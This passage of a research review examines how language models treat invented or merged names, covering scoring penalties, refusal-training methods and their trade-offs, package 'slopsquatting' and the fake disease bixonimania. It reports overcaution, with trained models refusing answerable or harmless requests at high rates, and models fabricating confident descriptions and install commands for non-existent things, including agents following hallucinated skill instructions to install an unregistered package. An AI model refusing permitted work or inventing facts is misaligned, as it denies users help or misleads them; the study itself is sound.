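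This simplifies to p > t. A threshold of 50 percent means a penalty of 1 point, the rule behind Artificial Analysis's net score. A threshold of 75 percent means a penalty of 3 (the paper gives 2, which must be a slip), and 90 percent means a penalty of 9. Vempala (2026), a co-author of the paper, calls tests of this kind "open rubric" evaluations in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

### What a penalty does for a merged entity

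Every description of *Penapis lusitanica* is wrong, but a model without that information may still assign some probability to its answer being right. In the earlier invented examples, a model assigned a 38 percent probability to its guess that an unfamiliar species lived in forests, or 86 percent to a desert if it had information about the genus. The table shows the expected score for each guess at these probabilities; a refusal always scores 0.

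| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold (%) | Expected score at 38% confidence | Expected score at 86% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 50 | −0.24 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 75 | −1.48 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 90 | −5.20 | −0.40 |

A penalty of 1 is enough to discourage the forest guess, but discouraging the desert guess takes a much larger one. The 86 percent may be a good estimate for ordinary questions about the genus, and it is badly wrong here only because a tester deliberately picked a name that belongs to nothing. Penalties can stop a model from giving low-confidence answers, but they do not lower its confidence when a made-up name is convincing.

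The theorem about birthdays does not directly cover merged entities either, because it assumes that each question has a right answer other than "I don't know".

### Replies to the argument

*Innovation* (2026), a theory paper, examines Kalai and Vempala's 2024 framework, on which newer work builds. The framework defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it stated something true that was not in Wikipedia. The 2025 paper largely avoids this problem by starting from a given set of false statements.

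Guo and Li's theorem implies that limited memory would cause some false acceptance even if nobody rewarded guessing. Both explanations could be true, but better scoring would fix only the incentive to guess.

The claim about scoring has experimental support. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. When only right answers earned a point, refusals disappeared early in training. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 32.5 percent of the questions before training and none afterwards. Its right answers rose from 23.0 to 37.0 percent, but its wrong answers also rose, from 44.5 to 63.0 percent. Questions about merged entities have no right answers, so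 training could not produce the same gain on them.

In the same experiments, Gao and colleagues also used a penalty as part of a training reward, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, the same rule as a 50 percent threshold. The models quickly began to refuse too much, and in some runs refused everything. Early in training, many groups of sampled answers contained only wrong answers and refusals. Refusals always scored higher, so training favoured them before the model had learned to answer more questions correctly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026) argues for changing how benchmarks score finished models, so this result does not refute it.

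### Teaching refusal by example

A simpler approach is to fine-tune a model on written examples of refusals. The examples have to match what that particular model does not know, so developers first test its knowledge. Meta described a recipe of this kind in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its report on the family that includes Llama 3.1:

1. Take a passage from the pre-training data.
2. Have the model write a factual question about the passage.
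3. Have the model answer the question several times without the passage.
4. Have the model judge whether the answers are correct, using the passage, and whether they are informative.
5. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, write a refusal and use it as the training example.

This recipe uses only questions that have answers, so any effect on merged entities must come from generalisation. The three Llama 3.1 models accepted the fewest merged names in *HalluLens*, but they were also cautious about answerable questions. The recipe may have caused these results, but they don't prove it did, because the Llama models differ from the other models in many other ways.

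Training on such examples can make a model refuse questions it could answer, as apparently happened with R-Tuning, a similar method from 2024. In the training data, R-Tuning replaces the answers to questions that the model gets wrong with "I don't know". Gao and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B using Natural Questions and then tested the model on other subjects. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, the model answered 81.7 percent correctly before the training. Afterwards it answered 10.3 percent correctly and refused 87.8 percent.

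### Apertus 1.5

The most direct evidence on merged entities comes from Apertus, a family of open models developed mainly by the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre CSCS. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) tested the v1.5 models and their predecessors on *HalluLens* in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*. The figures in the table are percentages.

| Result | 8B, version 1.0 | 8B, version 1.5 | 70B, version 1.0 | 70B, version 1.5 |
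|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented entities: refused | 27.0 | 87.1 | 61.5 | 87.9 |
| Merged entities: refused | 18.5 | 38.2 | 15.7 | 29.0 |
| Short questions about real things: refused | 9.4 | 13.3 | 18.7 | 17.1 |
| Short questions about real things: correct | 18.8 | 15.2 | 27.4 | 23.3 |
| Short questions about real things: wrong | 71.9 | 71.5 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| Long answers about real things: refused | 1.9 | 27.1 | 5.2 | 10.6 |

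The 8B model refused questions about wholly invented entities more than three times as often as before, and the 70B model refused most of those it had previously answered. A general increase in caution can explain little of this, because refusals of short questions about real things rose by only 4 points in the 8B model and fell slightly in the 70B model.

For merged entities, refusals roughly doubled, but the new 8B model still failed to refuse about 62 percent of the time, and the 70B model about 71 percent. These rates are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones because Xu and colleagues used a different judge model from Bang and colleagues. When Xu and colleagues repeated the scoring with a second judge, the rates changed by at most two percentage points, far too little to explain the gap between the two kinds of name.

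Even the 8B model's modest gain on merged entities may be mostly general caution. It refused about 20 points more often when asked about merged entities, but 25 points more often when asked for long answers about real things. Both tests ask for a description, so the model may have become more reluctant to write descriptions in general. There is better evidence that the 70B model became selective, since its refusals rose by 13 points for merged entities and 5 for real things.

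### Why did the gain carry over so weakly?

Xu and colleagues describe many training stages, none designed around merged names. After fine-tuning on example conversations, the models went through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and code. They then had preference training, in which a judge model scored several answers to the same prompt and the model learned to favour the best over the worst. For the 8B model, the judge was Qwen 3.6 27B, which scored only helpfulness. The 70B model had an extra round before this, in which another Qwen model scored truthfulness, honesty and instruction following as well as helpfulness. Only the 8B model had a final stage that aligned it with the project's charter, a published statement of principles. Both models refused about 87 or 88 percent of questions about wholly invented entities, so this last stage was probably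 not essential to the gain.

If preference training produced most of the gain, the judge model's weaknesses could explain the gap. A judge that treats a bookstore as probably fictional will score a refusal above praise of its collections. If the same judge treats *Penapis lusitanica* as a real bee, it may score a fluent description above "I don't know". All 13 models in *HalluLens* accepted merged names more often than wholly invented ones, so a judge model may well have the same weakness and pass it on to the model being trained.

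The gap may also come from the model itself. If tuning mainly teaches a model to act on a signal of unfamiliarity it already has, it will help little with names that do not trigger that signal. Or the two sets of names may differ in the subjects they cover. The Apertus results cannot distinguish between these explanations, but Xu and colleagues have released the model from each main training stage, so anyone can run the same test on every version to find out at which stage the two rates diverged.

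The new models also refuse many more harmless requests that look dangerous. On a test of such requests, the 8B model refused 3.6 percent after fine-tuning and 81.5 percent at the end of training, and the 70B model went from 2.9 to 67.6 percent. A model could reasonably decline some of these requests, so Xu and colleagues treat only the trend as meaningful. The 70B model's willingness to answer short factual questions hardly changed between versions, which suggests that safety refusals and refusals to answer factual questions can change independently.

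### Choosing a reward for "I don't know"

Reinforcement learning lets developers set the reward for a refusal directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a variable *r* for "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being right earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so refusing earns more when *p* is below (1 + *r*)/2.

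They trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, each with four answers and an "I don't know" option. The table compares the formula's threshold with what the models did.

| Reward for refusing | Confidence needed to answer (%) | Granite 3.3 2B refused (%) | Qwen 3 4B refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 50 | 78 | 16 |
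| 0.3 | 65 | 100 | 41 |

At a reward of −0.5, the threshold equals the chance of guessing one of four options correctly, so a model never gains by refusing, and neither model refused. At higher rewards, the formula predicts the direction of the change but not its size. Granite went from refusing almost no questions to refusing all of them within a narrow range of rewards. Qwen changed more gradually. At a reward of 0.3, its wrong answers fell from 27.3 to 10.3 percent, but its right answers also fell, from 65.4 to 48.0 percent. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

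On open-ended mathematics problems, the reward did not affect refusals at first, because Granite output "I don't know" so rarely before training that there was almost nothing to reward. Jha and colleagues had to fine-tune it on examples of refusal before the reward could work. A model that always describes merged entities could have the same problem.

### Rewards that depend on the question

A fixed reward treats every question alike. KARL, the method that Gao and colleagues developed, instead uses the model's own sampled answers to estimate whether it knows the fact:

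- If at least one sampled answer is right, right answers earn 1 point, and wrong answers and refusals both lose 1.
- If none is right, refusals earn 1 point and wrong answers lose 1.

In the first stage, the program applies this rule to some questions and rewards only right answers on the rest, so that the model learns to answer as many as it can. In the second stage, it applies the rule to all the questions. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions.

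| Training | Correct (%) | Refused (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 | 56.8 | 18.4 |
| Points for right answers only | 56.3 | 0 | 43.7 |
| Fixed rule of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |

Gao and colleagues emphasise that, compared with the untrained model, KARL cut wrong answers by 38.6 points and raised accuracy by 4 points. But its accuracy was 13.6 points lower than when reinforcement learning gave no reward for refusals. KARL still did better than the fixed rule, with 7.8 points more right answers and 5.2 points more wrong ones.

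KARL's rule also penalizes refusals when the model gets an answer right by luck. If a model writes eight answers, each with a 10 percent chance of being right, at least one will be right 57 percent of the time. No answer about a merged entity is ever right, so refusing would always earn the point if such questions were in the training set. Gao and colleagues trained on questions about real things, and their tests do not show how the method affects answers about merged entities.

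In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones lacked necessary information, such as the value of a variable, or rested on a false premise. The model earned 0.3 points for refusing an unanswerable question and another 0.7 for correctly explaining the problem. On answerable questions, it earned 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lost 1 for refusing. It also earned a point for using the required format.

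After training, the model refused 68.1 percent of the unanswerable questions in Liang and colleagues' test, up from 9.4 percent, and it gave a correct explanation with its refusal for 55.1 percent, up from 0.6 percent. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8 to 57.2 percent, and the false refusal rate rose only from 18.8 to 20.4 percent. When Liang and colleagues left the unanswerable questions out of training, accuracy reached 67.5 percent, but the model refused only 4.4 percent of the unanswerable questions. Teaching the model to refuse therefore reduced the gain in accuracy by about 10 points.

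Under the reward rule, a wrong answer to an answerable question loses no points and a refusal loses one, so the model should guess whenever it believes an answer exists. If the model could tell that the bee *Penapis lusitanica* does not exist, this rule would correctly lead it to refuse questions about the bee. But the rule also encourages the model to make up a habitat for *Nesomys narindaensis*, a real but obscure rodent.

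### How many right answers does caution cost?

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in models that search Wikipedia before answering questions that need several facts. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B by reinforcement learning with different shares of unanswerable questions. When the training set had no unanswerable questions, the model refused 0.5 percent of the test questions and answered 47.2 percent correctly. When 30 percent of the training questions were unanswerable, it refused 52.2 percent and answered 30.5 percent correctly.

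The same mixture had almost no effect on a model that had first learned to search from 5,000 worked examples. That model refused 1.8 percent of questions. A fixed reward for refusing also had unpredictable effects. A model trained without the worked examples refused 99.9 percent of questions when the reward was 0.05 points.

Their remedy sets a separate reward for each question. They first estimate the probability *p* that an ordinary version of the model answers it correctly, then start from a refusal reward of:

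1 − p^γ

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 called the "courage" factor. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. With γ at 0.2, the preferred setting, refusing has a higher expected reward than answering only when *p* is below about 25 percent. If γ is 1, the threshold is 50 percent. The program also lowers the reward when the model refuses more often than expected and raises it when the model refuses less often.

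With the worked examples and this reward, refusals rose from 1.2 to 19.2 percent, while accuracy fell only from 55.2 to 52.9 percent. The share of attempted answers that were right (precision) rose from 55.9 to 66.2 percent.

One way to compare the methods is to divide the fall in wrong answers by the fall in right answers. The last column of the table shows what this ratio would have been if the model had refused questions at random. All the figures are for test questions with known answers.

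| Training | Fall in right answers (points) | Fall in wrong answers (points) | Wrong answers avoided per right answer lost | Same, with random refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning, Llama 3.1 8B | 13.9 | 36.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| KARL, compared with points for right answers only | 13.6 | 27.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Refusal reward of 0.3, Qwen 3 4B | 17.4 | 17.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Abstain-R1, compared with no unanswerable questions | 10.3 | 9.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
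| Search model, 20% unanswerable questions | 4.7 | 24.1 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| Search model, 30% unanswerable questions | 16.7 | 35.0 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Search model, separate rewards, no worked examples | 3.4 | 19.5 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| Search model, separate rewards, worked examples | 2.3 | 15.7 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Every method beats random refusal, so all of these models learned something about which questions they would get wrong. The tests differ too much to rank the methods. A model's first refusals usually lose the fewest correct answers because they replace its least reliable ones, which helps explain why the search model did so much better with 20 percent unanswerable questions than with 30. At 20 percent, it came close to the result for separate rewards without worked examples. The main advantage of separate rewards may be control over the outcome, since the same mixtures of questions barely changed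 the model that had worked examples.

Refusing a question about a made-up name never loses a right answer, so any right answers lost are about real things. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 questions concern things that do not exist, and training makes a model refuse half of those but lowers its accuracy on the other 990 by 10 percentage points. Users would get 5 fewer descriptions of non-existent things and 99 fewer right answers. If the model also avoided two wrong answers for each right one it lost, users would get 198 fewer wrong answers about real things. Under these assumptions, nearly all the benefit of teaching refusal would come from questions about real things that the model does not know.

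## What happens in real use, and does looking the name up help?

People can merge names by accident. Someone who mixes up *The Old Man and the Sea* and *To the Lighthouse* may ask what happens in Hemingway's "The Old Man and the Lighthouse", and a patient who takes losartan and omeprazole may ask about the side effects of "losaprazole". It is unclear how often chatbots receive such questions. The evidence is better for computer code, because models sometimes merge names themselves when they write it, and public lists show which names exist.

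Most programs use packages, ready-made pieces of code that anyone can download from a public registry. The main registry is PyPI for the programming language Python, npm for JavaScript and crates.io for Rust. A programmer installs a package by typing a command with its name, which fails if no package has that name. But anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker who knows which names models tend to invent can publish malicious code under one of them. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

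### A merged name that spread

In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traces the name "react-codeshift" to two real npm packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. In October 2025, someone added 47 AI-written "skills" to a public code repository. Skills are files of instructions for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision). At least two of these files included an instruction to run react-codeshift, which did not exist. Other people copied the files, and by January 2026 the name was in 237 repositories.

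Eriksen then registered an empty package under the name. New packages usually get 60 to 100 downloads on the first day, from automated copying and security scans, and none afterwards. This one kept getting one to four a day. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the instructions, which is plausible, but the download counts do not show who downloaded the package.

### Asking for things that cannot or do not exist

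*Refusing the Impossible* tests what models do when the user names something that does not exist. Some of its 270 hand-written requests are impossible in principle, such as counting the distinct items in a stream of any length with a fixed amount of memory. Others ask for a plausible package, file or language feature that does not exist. The rest are mostly traps such as misspelled names. Anyone can download the 17 models it tests, which have between 6.7 billion and 671 billion parameters.

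Overall, the models hallucinated in 54 percent of their answers and refused in 31 percent. The other 15 percent were good answers of another kind, such as using the package whose name the user had misspelled. The table shows how often models of different sizes hallucinated.

| Model size | Impossible in principle (%) | Plausible but non-existent (%) | Non-existent npm and Rust packages only (%) | Misspellings and other traps (%) |
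|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7B (4 models) | 84 | 88 | 100 | 34 |
| 14B to 32B (8 models) | 49 | 71 | 90 | 10 |
| 80B and over (5 models) | 32 | 61 | 85 | 13 |

Larger models did much better on impossible requests but only somewhat better on non-existent things. This is probably because larger models can learn what is impossible from textbooks, but no text lists every package that doesn't exist. The models up to 32B ran in a compressed form that may have made them worse, so the comparison is imperfect. But two versions of GPT-OSS show the same pattern. The 120B version hallucinated less than the 20B version on impossible requests (26 against 30 percent) but not on non-existent things (80 against 79 percent).

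One large model, MiniMax-M3, hallucinated on only 31 percent of the requests for plausible non-existent things. It also failed to answer 28 of its 361 prompts, some of which were solvable, because its reasoning reached the output limit.

*Refusing the Impossible* includes some names that add a word to a real one, such as "serde_ultra", which is based on the real Rust package serde, but it has no set of names made by merging real ones. Sixteen of the 17 models accepted "dotenv-vault-lite" as a real npm package. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, gave an install command for it, a list of options and a security tip.

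About 66 percent of the hallucinated answers came with no warning. In another 19 percent, the model warned that the thing might not exist or that the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. In 13 percent, it solved a different problem without saying so. These shares are approximate, because the judge model and a human agreed on the type of hallucination only 67 percent of the time. Answers that gave a warning and then the code made up 29 percent of hallucinations in the three models that hallucinated least, compared with 4 percent in the two oldest.

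Hallucination rates also varied with the wording of the request. Models hallucinated on 64 percent of requests for an example for internal documentation and 43 percent of requests from someone learning the language. Each request had only one wording, so differences between the tasks could explain some of this gap. The models also received 91 solvable requests that closely resembled the others and refused only once in 1,547 attempts, so their refusals of the other requests did not come from general caution.

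### How often models invent package names themselves

Programmers more often describe a task and let the model choose the packages. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2 percent of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7 percent of those named by open models did not exist.

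Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Their rates ranged from 3.6 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, had a rate of 4.8 percent, so the gap between open and commercial models had closed, at least among leading models.

DeepSeek V3.2 also did much worse when users supplied the name than when it chose the name itself. In *Refusing the Impossible*, it accepted all 22 of the non-existent npm and Rust packages that users asked for. When it chose packages itself, about 95 percent of them were real. A low rate of inventing names is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to a user's mistaken one.

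The rates for Rust look much higher. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) found that 22 percent of the packages that six models referred to did not exist. However, in about 45 percent of these errors, the models had treated a real part of Rust's standard library as a separate package. Leaving these errors out would lower the rate to about 12 percent.

Even that figure may be too high. Five of the ten most frequent "invented" names look like real Rust types with a stray *t* in front, such as "trefcell" for RefCell. The *t* may come from the code for a tab, which programmers write as \t. If so, these errors came from the program that extracted the names, not from the models.

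Zheng and colleagues found no clear benefit from larger models, whereas *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports package hallucination rates 16 to 21 percentage points lower for the larger models in each family. Separating the results by programming language makes them easier to reconcile. In Python, 35.6 percent of the package names from a 1.3B DeepSeek model did not exist, compared with 12.6 percent for the 6.7B version. In Rust, the rates were closer, at 49.1 and 44.8 percent.

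### How many of these names are merged?

Spracklen and colleagues measured the edit distance between each invented package name and the nearest real one, which is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. For 37.9 percent of the invented names, the distance was three to five. Some accounts give this figure as 38 percent. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution*, a security company's blog post, attributes it to Spracklen and colleagues but describes these names as merging two real ones, which edit distance doesn't measure.

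That does not make them merged, because any two five-letter names are at most five edits apart, even if they have nothing in common. A merged name can also fall outside the range, because edit distance compares it with one real name at a time. "react-codeshift" is five edits from react-codemod and six from jscodeshift. If both source names had been longer, it could easily have been outside the range.

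To find the true share of merged names, someone would have to check whether each invented name has two source names. Churilov's categories are not based on this check either. Of the 104 names that all five models invented, 54 were one edit away from a real package's name, which suggests misspelling or a missing hyphen more than merging.

### What harm has followed?

Slopsquatting works only if models repeat the same invented names. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one ten more times. The original invented name came back all ten times in 43 percent of cases and did not come back at all in 39 percent. An attacker can therefore find names that a model will keep recommending.

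The best-known case is "huggingface-cli", a garbled version of a real package's name. Willison (2024) reports that the researcher Bar Lanyado registered a harmless package under this name and recorded 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba copied the wrong install command into the instructions for one of its public projects, according to DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack*.

Churilov looked for signs of real attacks and found that 25 of 2,282 invented names became real packages within about six months. At least one of these contained malware, which npm removed. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware. This is evidence that attackers use some of the names that models suggest, but not that anyone installed malware because of a model. The older malware may have had nothing to do with AI, since attackers have long registered names that resemble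 popular packages.

Part of Churilov's list of invented names was public by mistake during those six months. About 1 percent of the public names and about 1 percent of the unpublished names became real packages, so publication had no visible effect. The test could have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1 to about 10 percent.

### An invented disease

The best-known case in medicine is bixonimania, a wholly invented name for an eye condition made up by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg. The Slop's *Researchers Invented Fake Disease AI Believed Every Word* explains that she chose a ridiculous name on purpose, since "mania" is a psychiatric term that would not be used for an eye condition. In spring 2024 she posted two fake papers about it online. One contained the statement "this entire paper is made up". Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled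 the internet* reports that the supposed funders included the "University of Fellowship of the Ring".

Less than three weeks later, chatbots were describing the condition as real. According to a blog post by Pacheco-Torgal (2026) that links to *Nature*, Microsoft's Copilot called it intriguing and relatively rare, Google's Gemini advised users to see an ophthalmologist, and Perplexity estimated that it affected one person in 90,000. Users did not need to know the name, because ChatGPT could suggest bixonimania to people who described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*.

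Three weeks is probably too short for several companies to have retrained their models on the fake papers, so at least some of the chatbots more likely found them by searching the web. If so, looking the name up caused the error, and a model without search might have replied that it had no information about the condition.

These examples do not show how often chatbots accept invented diseases. The Slop reports second-hand on a test by Omar and colleagues, in which six models hallucinated between 50 and 82 percent of the time when given fabricated medical terms. That range does not separate merged terms from wholly invented ones. The best figures for merged medical terms are still those from *HalluLens* and *PHANTOMBENCH*, where even specialist medical models often failed.

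### Checking a name against a registry

A program can look up every software package name in the registry before anyone installs the package. This catches names that nobody has registered, but Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues warn in *Package Hallucinations* (2025) that it misses a name once an attacker has registered it. The attacker can also add convincing documentation to reassure anyone who checks further.

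Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, combined a PyPI lookup with a classifier that uses each package's name and registry details. Half of the names the system flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality packages with names resembling those of well-known projects, so the lookup alone would not have flagged them.

A lookup can also reject correct code. Python programs refer to a package by its module name, which may differ from the name in the registry. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted some of these module names as inventions and relied on outdated lists of packages. After Churilov corrected both problems and checked the live registries, every model's measured rate of invented names fell by about a fifth.

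Another approach is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant text and adds it to the prompt before the model answers. Spracklen and colleagues added five statements about real packages that suited the task, and Zheng and colleagues did something similar for Rust. Both teams also asked the model to check its own package names and rewrite the code if it found a mistake. The table shows the percentage of package names that did not exist.

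| Model and language | No help | Retrieval | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, Python | 16.1 | 12.2 | 13.0 |
| CodeLlama 7B, Python | 26.3 | 13.4 | 25.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 236B, Rust | 21.9 | 20.0 | 18.7 |
| OpenCoder 8B, Rust | 19.3 | 18.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, Rust | 20.1 | 20.4 | 17.8 |

Retrieval halved the rate at which CodeLlama invented packages but made little difference in Rust. If some of the Rust errors came from the program that extracted the names, no change to the prompt could have removed them. Self-checking barely helped CodeLlama, probably because it tended to call almost any package valid when asked. DeepSeek Coder was better at spotting packages it had invented and improved more.

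These controlled comparisons do not test what happens when a user asks about a merged name. Retrieval gave the models real packages to choose from, rather than looking up a name the user had already chosen.

### Searching the web

Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer. Jung and Gonen informally observed that searching often helps the chatbots refuse questions about non-existent concepts, probably because the search finds nothing. They did not measure the effect.

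One clinical system gives a rough idea of how much checking can help. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* reports that the hallucination rate of the system, MedROAD V2, fell from about 10 percent to about 3 percent when web checks became mandatory, but answers took three to five times as long. Those figures cover errors in clinical text generally, so they do not show how much search would help with *Penapis lusitanica*.

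Access to search does not by itself teach a model to refuse. Zhang and colleagues trained models that could search Wikipedia, and when all the training questions had answers, the models refused almost no questions.

Jung and Gonen point out three limits of web search:

- **Rare terms.** A search may find a few pages about a real but obscure thing, and the model may still make up the rest.
- **Other languages.** Searches in languages other than English may find too little about real things, so the model refuses questions it should answer.
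- **Restricted settings.** Hospitals and national security agencies, for example, may not allow a model to search, for reasons of privacy or safety. Some users also lack the resources.

False refusals are the problem in other languages, and they can also happen with obscure species in English. In the earlier invented example, 198 of the 208 species names unfamiliar to the model were real and 10 were made up. Suppose a search finds nothing for the 10 made-up names and also misses 5 percent of the real ones, or about 10. About half of the names without results would then be real. The model could truthfully report that it found nothing, but it would often be wrong if it concluded that the species did not exist.

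A search for a merged name may also return pages about the real things whose names were combined. For example, a search for *Penapis lusitanica* could return pages about Chilean bees and pages about the gold-striped salamander. If the model doesn't check whether any page contains the full name, it might combine the pages into a description that cites real sources.

Search results can also repeat an invented name. Before Eriksen registered react-codeshift, a web search could have found it in more than 200 repositories, all copied from one source. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India cited the fake bixonimania papers in an article in the medical journal *Cureus*, which later retracted it.

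Counting pages is therefore a poor way to check a name. Finding out where the name came from is more useful. For a species, this means finding the publication that first described it, and for a package, it means finding out who published it and when.
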